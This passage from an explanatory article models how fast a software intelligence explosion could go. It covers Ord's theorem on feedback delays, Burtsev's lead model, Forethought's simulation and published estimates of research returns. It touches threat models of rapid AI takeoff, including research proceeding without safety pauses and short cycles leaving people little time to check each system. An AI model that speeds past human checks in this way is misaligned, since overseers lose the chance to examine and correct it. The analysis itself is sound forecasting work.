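In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the time two to three and a half times as long, compared with 20 percent longer in the simpler calculation. The simpler calculation assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as software progress speeds up. The spreadsheet assumes that runs still take 30 or 100 days when software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Retraining would therefore cause a longer delay if AI took over research suddenly than if it took over gradually. Forethought presents this work as a rough research note.

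All these calculations allow training runs to become as short as necessary. Davidson assumes that a model needing half the computation can finish training in half the time, and warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if this is wrong.

### Ord's theorem

Toby Ord's argument begins with that missing lower limit. The equation behind r allows hyperbolic growth because it treats feedback as instant.

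Each trip round a feedback loop takes time. If a microphone stands 30 meters from its loudspeaker, the howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to travel back to the microphone each time. Those steps are too short to matter for most purposes, but the equivalent steps in AI research can last months.

Ord therefore tracks how much each trip round the loop adds to A, the software level, and how long the trip takes. If every trip takes six months, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each one starts from a finite level and adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date, however quickly the gains grow from one trip to the next. The same is true if trips get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, even one second.

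A can reach infinity at a finite date only if infinitely many trips fit into a finite time. If the first trip takes 1 year and each later trip takes half as long as the one before, all the trips together take two years. Trips of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't shrink fast enough, because that series has no finite sum.

Once infinitely many trips fit, very little has to happen on each of them. Adding the same amount every time is enough, and so is adding smaller and smaller amounts, as long as their sum has no limit. Ord's singularity theorem combines the two requirements:

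A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the trip times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum.

A loop can't make up for failing one requirement by doing very well on the other. Ord gives the example of a loop whose nth trip takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. It grows extremely fast but never reaches infinity in finite time. Another loop, whose nth trip takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of a year, and adds just 1/n to A, does reach infinity in finite time.

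The table compares halving trips with a fixed six-month cycle. Each trip doubles software in both cases.

| Trip | Software level afterwards | Length if trips halve | Finished, if trips halve | Finished, if trips take six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 months | month 12 | month 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 months | month 18 | month 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 months | month 21 | month 18 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 weeks | month 22.5 | month 24 |
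| 5 | 32 | 3 weeks | month 23.25 | month 30 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours | month 23.98 | month 60 |
| 20 | 1 million | 1 minute | just before month 24 | month 120 |

The fixed cycle is ahead for the first three trips. The halving loop then overtakes it and completes every later trip before the end of the second year. That would require finding an improvement, training a successor and deploying it in about a minute on the twentieth trip, and in less than a tenth of a second on the thirtieth. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero.

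### A six-month cycle in the research equation

A fixed cycle rules out infinity, but it doesn't rule out very fast growth. Suppose that AI does all the research and a company deploys a new AI system every six months. Improvements found during a cycle make further ones harder to find straight away, but they add no research effort until the next system is ready. Let software start out growing at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year. Applying the research equation over half a year then gives

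(next A)^β = (current A)^β + 0.5 × β × (current A)^λ

The table uses this formula with λ at 1, and compares the results with instant feedback.

| Time | r = 1.25, instant | r = 1.25, six-month cycle | r = 2, instant | r = 2, six-month cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.1 | 2.4 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 2 years | 13 | 6.6 | infinite | 13 |
| 3 years | 98 | 22 | | 370 |
| 4 years | 3,100 | 95 | | 10 million |
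| 5 years | infinite | 600 | | 3 × 10²⁴ |

When r is 2, the cycle postpones the most extreme growth by only a year or two. When r is 1.25, it greatly slows growth in the first several years. Software improves 2.4-fold in the first year and about 3.3-fold in the third, close to the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues use for recent progress. In the fifth year it improves more than sixfold. An r above one therefore doesn't by itself make the pace unmanageable.

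Growth in the six-month columns is still faster than exponential. Each trip eventually multiplies the logarithm of A by about r, so when r is 2, each trip roughly squares the software level. Ord finds that growth like this, which is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time, is the usual result once feedback takes time.

### Burtsev's delay result

Mikhail Burtsev's model of a small lead has a similar limit. The delay doesn't move the threshold, but it does slow the lead's growth. With R for his reproduction number, v for the rate at which capability is rising, σ for the hardening and τ for the delay, Burtsev finds that a lead near the threshold grows at a rate of about

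vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

If research is slow or the delay is short, the denominator is close to one and the delay hardly matters. Faster research raises v, which increases both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The rate then levels off near (R − 1)/τ, which is the reactor formula with R in place of k and the delay in place of the generation time. The exact limit, which also holds far from the threshold, is

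growth rate of a lead → ln(R) / τ

The growth rate of a neutron population has the same form. The population multiplies by k once per generation, so its exponential growth rate is ln(k) divided by the generation time. When k is close to one, ln(k) is almost equal to k − 1.

With an R of 2, a hardening of 0.5 and a delay of six months, a lead doubles in about two years if software is growing at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year. At 1,000 percent a year, it doubles in about eight months, whereas without the delay it would double in less than two. However fast research becomes, the lead can't double in less than six months, because it can double at most once per delay.

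So buying more chips or otherwise speeding up research can make a company's growing lead grow faster only up to a point. To go beyond that, the company has to shorten the cycle or raise R. The half-year delay in Burtsev's main simulations is an assumption, and he uses values between 0.3 and 1 year for different groups of companies.

### How short a cycle could become

Training runs and experiments consist partly of computations that must wait for the results of earlier ones, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they don't make these sequential computations finish sooner. Faster chips would, but a software explosion assumes that the chips stay the same.

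Coordination also limits how much can happen in a fixed time. In Trammell's example, a factory that makes robots can't double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many engineers join the team, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. The calculation with a six-month cycle and r at 2 leaves out this limit. Its growth between years three and four depends on a workforce thousands of times larger than the original dividing up research without its members hindering one another.

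Trammell's model limits how much research can usefully happen at once, but better ways of dividing and combining work can raise that ceiling. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual threshold for r still applies. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough for exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising. Trammell still thinks an explosion is likely, and that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge and share all their records. But hardly anyone has studied how fast the ceiling rises.

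### Fast and slow loops together

AI research has fast feedback, from better scaffolds, prompts and ways of running existing models, and slow feedback, from training new ones. If the fast feedback alone has a loop strength below one, its gains die out and further progress has to wait for the next model, just as the Chicago pile had to wait for its delayed neutrons. If its loop strength is above one, progress can accelerate without waiting for a training run, which would be the counterpart of prompt criticality.

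Forethought considers a very fast explosion possible without retraining models from scratch, because running them more efficiently and improving them after training could bring large gains. Ord is more doubtful. He expects that an AI agent repeatedly redesigning its own scaffold would soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stayed the same, since the scaffold is only a small part of what makes AI good at research. His view seems more plausible for scaffolds alone, but neither source measures the combined strength of all the fast feedback.

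A slow loop is also a less dependable protection in AI research than in a reactor. Nuclear physics fixes how long the fragments take to release their neutrons, but AI companies can shorten their training runs and have good commercial reasons to do so.

### Ord's phases of an explosion

If generation times can fall a long way but not to zero, Ord expects growth to change character several times. In the case he finds plausible, each trip improves AI by the same percentage:

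| Phase | What happens to the loop | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do all the research | Exponential, at a human pace |
| 1 | AI does more and more of it, and trips get shorter | Faster than exponential |
| 2 | Trips reach their minimum length | Exponential, at a machine pace |
| 3 | AI approaches some limit on its abilities | Slows and levels off |

A hyperbola might fit growth well in phase 1, while the trips are getting shorter, and if extended it would reach infinity at a certain date. The trips would stop getting shorter before then, and growth in phase 2 would be exponential, or linear if each trip added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage.

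The speed of phase 2 depends heavily on the minimum length of a trip. Suppose each trip improves software by 25 percent. With a six-month minimum, software improves by 56 percent a year, which is slower than recent progress. With a one-week minimum, it becomes about 100,000 times better in a year. The improvement is finite in both cases.

Ord warns that progress could be dangerously fast even if the shape of growth never changed. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, while safety research and public institutions might not speed up nearly as much. The length of a trip also limits how long people have to examine one AI system before it has built the next. If a trip took six months, they could run lengthy tests and change course between systems, but if it took a week, they would probably have to rely on AI to do most of the checking.

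## How returns decline as research proceeds

In the last of Ord's phases, AI approaches some limit on its abilities and progress levels off. The research equation has no such phase while r stays constant. As Ord points out, the standard equation makes progress harder in the same proportion at every scale, and that kind of difficulty can't stop progress.

As research proceeds, ideas can get harder to find at a steady rate, which β measures and a constant r already includes. But r can also fall as software approaches the limit of how much it can improve.

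### Harder ideas and falling returns

If no research is duplicated, so that λ is 1, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before:

| r | Research for the next doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.25 | 16 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times |

Ideas get harder to find even when r stays constant. If r stays at 1.5, the twentieth doubling takes about 6,500 times as much research as the first.

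When r falls, the multiple in the second column grows. As r approaches zero, the next doubling takes more research than any workforce could do.

Returns to software research must decline eventually, since no program could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a top scientist. Where the limit lies is much less clear. Ord lists several possible limits. Neural networks may fall far short of the best possible algorithms for the same chips, and the available training data may leave out much of what a system would need to learn. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and would fail to predict chaotic systems. An intelligence explosion might also stall well before reaching any of these limits, because of some weakness in the AI that started it or because the system became too complex to improve. Two explosions that started from different systems could therefore end at different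 levels of ability.

### Burn-up

A reactor also uses up its fuel. As its uranium nuclei split, fewer remain to split, and k would fall below one if operators did not intervene. *Core Burnup*, a training page for reactor operators, explains that they compensate by withdrawing control rods or diluting the neutron absorber dissolved in the coolant. Fresh fuel therefore has to be more reactive than is needed to keep k at one. The European Nuclear Society's glossary entry *excess reactivity* describes how the rods and the absorber offset this surplus. According to the National Academies, fuel designers also add absorbers that burn away as the fuel becomes less reactive.

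Burn-up is extremely slow compared with a neutron generation. The generation times in *Prompt And Delayed Neutrons Summary* imply an average of about 0.08 seconds with delayed neutrons included. Operators typically refuel a power reactor once a year or less often (Fullmer, 1982), so the reactor goes through nearly 400 million generations on one load of fuel. If a year of burn-up would lower k by 0.1 without any adjustment, each generation would lower it by about a quarter of a billionth. Temperature changes can alter k much faster, but a calculation covering the next thousand generations can ignore the effect of burn-up on k.

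Software may have far fewer doublings left. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates that training efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI takes over AI research, or 20 to 53 doublings. Davidson and Houlden count each of these as about two doublings of software, because more efficient training also produces more capable researchers. That leaves only about 40 to 106 software doublings, each of which uses up between 1 and 2.5 percent of the remaining room for improvement.

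Operators also release a reactor's surplus reactivity gradually, which keeps k at one until the fuel is nearly spent. AI companies have no reason to hold back their easiest improvements, so nothing keeps r constant.

### Twenty doublings

With so few doublings available, it matters less whether r is slightly above or below one. Suppose r is constant, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. Twenty doublings make software about a million times better.

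| r | Length of the twentieth doubling | Time for all twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9 days | 12 months |
| 1 | 1 month | 20 months |
| 0.9 | 4.3 months | 46 months |

The software improves a millionfold in every row, though this takes almost four times as long at 0.9 as at 1.1. The difference would matter a lot to anyone living through it, but it is one of degree.

The difference between the two sides of the threshold becomes absolute only after many doublings. The modeled level of software becomes infinite after about 16 months if r is 1.1, but never does if r is 0.9. In the first case, all the doublings after the twentieth together take less than five months. But if software can double only twenty times, progress stops before this difference appears.

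A neutron population goes through many more generations than software research does, so it is easier to tell whether k is above or below 1. A few hundred generations take well under a minute in a power reactor, and by then a population with k at 1.1 would be enormous and one with k at 0.9 would have died out.

### When r falls through one

Now let r start at 1.5 and fall by 0.05 with each doubling, so it reaches 1 after ten doublings and would reach 0 after thirty. As before, λ is 1, the first doubling takes a month and feedback is instant.

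| Doublings completed | r | Growth rate, compared with the start | Months elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| 18 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| 22 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 17 |
| 24 | 0.3 | 0.008 | 62 |

The growth rate peaks at about four times its starting value when r falls to one. The number of neutrons in a reactor also peaks when k falls through one. If r had stayed at 1.5, the model would have reached infinity after 4.8 months. With r falling, software has improved about a thousandfold by then.

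Progress is still very fast just after the peak. Software improves more than 250-fold between the tenth doubling and the eighteenth, even though r is below one the whole time. By the eighteenth doubling, the growth rate is back to roughly where it started. Progress then slows abruptly, and the twenty-fourth doubling takes almost three years.

Over the first twenty doublings, r averages about one. These doublings take only 10 months, half as long as they would if r stayed at one, because r is higher early on and this speeds up all the later doublings.

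The height of the peak depends heavily on where r starts. With the same fall of 0.05 per doubling:

| Starting r | Doublings until r reaches one | Peak growth rate, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2 | 1.1 times |
| 1.2 | 4 | 1.35 times |
| 1.5 | 10 | 4.2 times |
| 2 | 20 | 84 times |

Whether r exceeds one is the main question when r is constant, but if r falls as research proceeds, its starting distance above one and its rate of decline matter more. A starting r of 1.1, for example, is above the threshold but raises the growth rate by only 10 percent.

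It also becomes harder to say what counts as an explosion. Tadepalli's definition, which suits a mathematical model better than a forecast, excludes temporary accelerations. By that definition, no loop with a ceiling can produce an explosion, not even the one in which progress becomes 84 times as fast.

### Forethought's model

Davidson and Houlden's paper is the most detailed attempt to work out how large an explosion would be if r falls. Their scenario starts when a company has AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labor, but its stock of chips stays the same. They also assume that people do not pause the research to check that it is safe or to understand what the AI has done.

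The simulation needs four inputs. Forethought gives each one a range and draws values from it at random:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Factors of ten in training efficiency before the limit | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of pace per doubling of AI labor | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The first input is the immediate effect of all the new labor, before any feedback. Five AI researchers, asked directly, estimated that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, with a typical answer of 5. If software accounts for half of all progress, the typical answer implies that software progress would be 10 times as fast. When the same researchers estimated each source of the gain separately, their answers implied 28 times. A simple economic model gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central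 estimate of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

The estimate of r already accounts for the fixed supply of computing power for experiments, so it corresponds to the loop strength. At the middle values of λ (0.6) and β (0.25), r would be 2.4 if research needed only labor. Because only half of each gain returns as research effort, r is 1.2.

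The expected decline in r also affects its starting value. Davidson and Houlden first estimated that r is now 1.7. They then assumed that it would fall to zero as software improved by ten factors of ten, or by 0.17 for each one. Since they expected software to improve by about three factors of ten before 2030, they subtracted 0.5. On this estimate, research by people and early AI systems will lower r to about 1.2 before the simulated explosion begins, removing most of its margin above one.

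### How far away is the limit?

Forethought estimates the distance to the limit by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. If training the first AI that can take over AI research needs about 10²⁸ operations, that training is 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. Given the uncertainty in both numbers, the gap could be anywhere from a factor of 100 to a factor of 1 million.

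Human learning is not the best possible either, so Davidson and Houlden list ways to improve on it:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Learning from much more data than one life provides | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
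| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Together, these multiply to between 4 and 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden thought the top of that range was extremely high and suspected some double counting, so they reduced the top to 10. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives the total of 6 to 16 factors of ten.

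These gains would be much larger than any measured so far. The training efficiency of systems at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, improved about a hundredfold in three years, and Forethought knew of no well-documented gain much larger than that.

In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero when software reaches its limit, so it has half its starting value after half the doublings. Davidson and Houlden warn that this could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early, perhaps because further progress needs enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limit.

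At the middle values, r drops from 1.2 to 1 after a sixth of the distance, when training has become about 70 times as efficient. The pace of progress rises by only about 30 percent in that time. In the typical run, then, most of the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump, and r mainly determines how long that speed lasts.

### The results

Forethought states its results in years of overall AI progress at the pace of 2020 to 2024, when better software and more computing power contributed about equally. Three years of progress in one year therefore means six years of software progress. That much progress is comparable to the step from the first version of ChatGPT to o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model.

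| Amount of progress | Chance that it happens within one year | Chance that it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Ten years of progress in one year would require a distant limit on software and an r that stays high until software is close to that limit. Thirty years of progress in one year would require a limit about 30 factors of ten away, or a new kind of AI research that the simulation does not cover.

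Two variants of the simulation gave broadly similar answers. Allowing for the time needed to retrain models hardly changed the results. In the other variant, AI takes over research gradually over five years, and the chance of ten years of progress in one rises to 32 percent. Because this version starts earlier, Davidson and Houlden raised the middle value of r to 1.7 and moved the limit three orders of magnitude further away. A gradual takeover should use up the easy improvements first, and Davidson later explained that with unchanged inputs this version would have been slower.

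Other forecasts differ widely. According to Forethought, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an explosion could last for more than one factor of ten, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom finds it plausible that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks.

### Are the inputs guesses?

When Davidson posted the paper online, one reader objected that the model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. The reader asked why a better learning algorithm should be worth 3 to 30 times, and not 300 times or 3 million, since the laws of physics hardly rule out such numbers. The reader also worried that the probability distributions and economic equations would make people think the forecast had more evidence behind it than it did.

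Davidson agreed about the learning algorithm entry, which covered every improvement not listed elsewhere, and called it especially ungrounded. He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess the gains and then asked others to review the guesses. He also accepted that the uncertainty about the limit was probably wider than his range, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely than in the simulation.

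He disagreed that the model was too complicated, because it takes four lines of code and writing it down lets other people see what their own guesses imply. He also thought the paper contained some real evidence about the size of an explosion. For example, r could already be below one. Even if it starts above one, it could well fall below one over ten orders of magnitude of improvement, which is a very large gain by the standards of most technologies. After the exchange, he added stronger warnings to the paper.

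The paper's first guess for the top of the range for improvements on human learning was 12 factors of ten, later reduced to 10. A different reader found that the listed gains added up to 14. Davidson corrected the sum but kept the 10, and also tested a top value of 16. The higher value barely changed the chance of three years of progress in one year, but it raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year by about 10 percentage points, from a base of about 15%.

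The objection therefore weakens the ten-year figure much more than the three-year one. Three years of progress uses up only three factors of ten, well within even the lowest estimate of the room available. The three-year figure depends much more on the initial speed-up, which has several separate estimates, although those too come largely from asking a few researchers.

Readers also questioned whether one number can describe the returns to all software research. Much recent progress came from training on text that people had already written, and AI researchers can't find another source of text as large as the internet. Davidson called the treatment of data one of the model's biggest weaknesses. He thought AI might make up for the shortage by creating training material for the skills it most needed to improve.

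### A forecast with constant returns

A forecast's conclusion can depend on whether r stays constant or falls. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate how soon progress would become ten times as fast if AI did all the research and r stayed constant. They use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. If the initial doubling time is 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, or roughly 17 months.

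Chan and colleagues say that r must eventually drop below one because of computational and physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Their calculation describes what happens if r hasn't yet dropped below one.

Suppose instead that r falls evenly to zero over 11 orders of magnitude in training efficiency, the middle of Forethought's range, with everything else unchanged. The pace then peaks at about five times its starting value after some 20 months and never reaches tenfold. The first few doublings are nearly the same in both cases, so the two would be hard to tell apart during the first year.

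### Burtsev's finite frontier

Burtsev reaches a similar pattern from his model of a small lead. Burtsev puts today's AI at 0 on a logarithmic scale of research capability and the limit of the current approach at 1. At capability x, the productivity of research without help from AI is

productivity = (1 − x)²

Halfway to the limit, research is a quarter as productive as at the start. The hardening, or the rate at which progress gets harder, is 2/(1 − x), where x is the fraction of the way to the limit. It therefore doubles by the halfway point and grows without bound near the limit. As long as the gain from better AI stays finite, the reproduction number must eventually fall below one and approach zero.

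The gain itself rises for a while. Burtsev assumes that half of the potential benefit of better AI currently survives testing, training and deployment, and that this fraction climbs toward one as AI improves. The reproduction number is therefore

reproduction number = a × fraction that survives × (1 − x) / 2

where a is the strength of the feedback when nothing is lost. Since the fraction rises while the remaining room shrinks, the number goes up at first and then comes down.

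He compares four strengths of feedback with a case that has none. He places artificial general intelligence at 0.5 on the scale and superintelligence at 0.8.

| Scenario | a | Reproduction number at the start | Highest value | Years to general intelligence | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
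| Weakly supercritical | 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

In the smooth-scaling scenario, the reproduction number stays well below one. Feedback still brings general intelligence forward by almost three years and superintelligence by about 22 years. Superintelligence moves more because unaided research has become very slow by that point, so even weak help saves a lot of time.

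In the weakly supercritical scenario, the number rises above the threshold of one so gently that an observer might not notice. It stays there only between about 0.11 and 0.30 on the scale, and falls back below one well before AI reaches general intelligence. But the lead gained in that time is permanent. Superintelligence arrives about 12 years after general intelligence, compared with 72 years without feedback.

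With the strongest feedback, AI passes both milestones less than half a year apart, while the number is still above one. The starting point and the limit are the same in every case, so these large differences come only from the strength of the feedback.

The years mean little because Burtsev set the 24-year baseline to match surveys, including one from 2023, in which experts predicted artificial general intelligence around 2050. He chose the other settings to illustrate different kinds of behavior, since no direct measurements of them exist.

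Burtsev's simulations also don't independently support the way r falls in Forethought's model. If the gain is constant, his reproduction number is proportional to 1 − x, so it falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. Davidson and Houlden assume the same decline for r. Neither Burtsev nor Davidson and Houlden derive this linear decline from evidence about software.

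### New paradigms

The limit in Burtsev's model applies to one research paradigm, such as today's neural networks and their training methods. Burtsev points out that a new architecture or a theoretical advance could raise the limit. The reproduction number would then rise immediately, because there would be more room for improvement.

In the weakly supercritical scenario, the number has fallen to 0.3 at 0.8 on the scale. If a discovery then moves the limit from 1 to 1.5, the remaining room grows from 0.2 to 0.7 and the number rises to 1.05, so self-amplifying progress starts again. Burtsev expects that AI research could go through several such episodes, each ending as it exhausts the opportunities of one paradigm.

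Refueling is the nearest equivalent in a reactor to a new paradigm. Operators know when the next load of fuel will arrive and how reactive it will be, but nobody can schedule a new paradigm or predict how much further progress it will allow. A reactor also can't refuel itself, whereas AI researchers might find the next paradigm themselves, and more capable ones might find it sooner. Burtsev's model, however, treats the discovery as coming from outside the loop.

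A value of r measured today can therefore mislead, since it may be above one and about to fall, or below one shortly before a discovery raises it. Ord reaches the same conclusion mathematically. Without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, returns over a limited stretch of progress can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because much stronger returns at one stage can offset weak returns at another. He still counts high returns as some evidence for an explosion, and suggests also looking at how returns have been changing.

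## How well r can be measured

Physicists can work out how much fuel a reactor needs for k to reach one before they load that much. They put a steady source of neutrons inside, add fuel in stages, and count neutrons after each addition. Below the threshold, the count settles at the source's own count multiplied by M = 1/(1 − k), so

1/M = 1 − k

M grows without limit as k approaches one, but 1/M falls to zero. Physicists plot 1/M against the amount of fuel, draw a line through the points, and extend it to zero. In this example, k rises in proportion to the number of fuel rods:

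| Fuel rods | Neutrons counted per second | 1/M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 40 | 167 | 0.6 |
| 60 | 250 | 0.4 |
| 80 | 500 | 0.2 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

A line through the first three rows already gives 100 rods as the threshold. In a real reactor the points don't lie exactly on a line, so operators redraw it after each addition and add less fuel each time as they get closer. Fermi's team tracked the Chicago pile in much the same way, and knew roughly which layer would make it critical.

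A similar plot for AI research would have to show the speedup in progress from AI feedback, since the same formula applies to a feedback loop below the threshold. But a neutron count settles within minutes, while the speedup from a stronger loop takes years to build up, and by then companies have replaced their AI systems several times. It is also hard to know how fast a company would have progressed without AI.

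Estimates of r therefore come from the record of past research, nearly all of which people did.

### Two growth rates

Under steady growth, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. In Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07, which is 0.92 divided by 0.86, efficiency doubled about 1.33 times a year and research staff about 1.24 times. The 95 percent range is 0.45 to 2.52. Much of that width comes from the efficiency figure, which is a weighted average of four measurements. Each one alone would give a different r:

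| Measurement of efficiency | Growth rate per year | r, if staff grew at 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running models that reach a fixed score on a science test, adjusted for better hardware | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Computation needed to train language models to a fixed level | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Computation needed to train image classifiers to a fixed level | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

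The first measurement gets half the weight because the cost of running models determines how many AI researchers a company's chips can support. But it covers only models that anyone can download, from April 2024 to November 2025. The other three cover roughly a decade but concern training. Tadepalli concedes that the staff figures match neither period well, since they mostly start in late 2022.

The assumption of steady growth may also be wrong. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who have made their own estimates of r, think there is only weak evidence that software progress has had a constant rate, and suggest that reasoning models may have sped it up. If progress has been accelerating, the ratio is lower than the true r, because difficulty has not yet caught up with effort. For example, suppose r is 1.25, λ is 1 and effort grows at 0.86 a year. If the growth rate of software is itself rising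 by about 22 percent a year, the ratio is 0.96, which is below the threshold of 1 although r is above it.

If AI has been doing research that the staff count leaves out, total effort grew faster than staff, and the ratio comes out too high. Tadepalli assumes that AI did little of the work in the years he used. That assumption will get harder to defend as companies hand more research to AI, so newer data won't necessarily give a better estimate.

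### Published estimates

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change and estimate how much playing strength it adds. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests. It estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the data don't rule out a value above one.

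Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming, and programs that solve logic puzzles called SAT problems. For each field it had only one data point, an average rate of improvement over several years. It started with a wide range of possible values for r and narrowed the range using that data point and the number of people publishing in the field. The middle estimate was above one in all four fields, but none of the results was statistically significant. Epoch AI gave more weight to chess because the data were better.

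Later estimates build on this work. Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, used Epoch AI's figure for computer vision, and Davidson and Houlden also started from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill counted published papers instead of authors and added an estimate for language models.

| Source | Field | Measure of research effort | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Chess programs | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
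| Epoch AI, 2024 | Computer vision | Authors publishing | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | AI research at the start of an explosion | Adjusted from computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Leading AI companies | Staff and chips | 1 | none given |
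| Tadepalli, 2026 | Leading AI companies | Staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable because some are 90 percent intervals, some are 95 percent, and Davidson and Houlden chose theirs by judgment. Their figure of 1.2 also allows for a fixed supply of chips and some decline in r, which the other figures do not.

Only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above one. The chess and vision figures from 2024 are mainly of historical interest now, since they describe research that people did before AI could help much. All the estimates are well above the figure for the US economy, which Epoch AI put at 0.25 when it repeated the calculation by Bloom and colleagues. Together, the estimates are fairly good evidence that software has unusually high returns, but weak evidence that r is above one.

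### What counts as research effort

A company's total headcount is a poor measure of its research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it includes people who do no research, and would like companies to publish separate figures for researchers and engineers, by seniority. If Tadepalli's companies had doubled their research staff each year while total staff grew slightly faster, r would be 1.33 instead of 1.07.

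Researchers also use ideas from other fields and organizations. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network. Most language models use them, but the idea draws heavily on computer vision research, so a count of papers about language leaves out some of the effort. Similarly, a count of OpenAI's staff leaves out the academic research they learned from.

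Ho and Whitfill think that including academia would probably raise r, because academic research has grown more slowly than the AI companies. The same gains would then have come from a smaller increase in effort. But they note that outside ideas may count for less, since few people outside the largest companies can show that an idea works in the largest models.

Computing power raises the opposite problem. Companies have been buying chips even faster than they hire, and researchers use those chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to final training runs in 2024, and the rest went to experiments. If part of the progress came from the extra experiments, a calculation based on staff alone overstates the researchers' contribution.

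One solution is to average the growth rates of staff and computing power, weighted by what a company spends on each. A sensible company would move money between the two until an extra dollar bought the same amount of research either way. An input's share of spending would then equal the percentage by which research rises when that input rises by 1 percent. Ho and Whitfill put two thirds of the weight on computing power, which grew at 1.3 a year, and one third on staff, which grew at 0.85, so effort grew at about 1.15 a year.

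With efficiency growing at 0.92 a year, r depends heavily on the choice:

| What counts as research effort | Growth rate per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at leading AI companies | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Staff and computing power at leading companies | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Research and engineering staff across the whole sector | 0.21 | 4.4 |

The last row uses a figure that Tadepalli mentions but does not adopt, growth of about 23 percent a year in the sector's workforce. This measure is surely too broad, because it includes many people whose work never reaches a leading model. But the true measure of effort probably lies between the narrow counts and the broad one, so r could be above or below the threshold.

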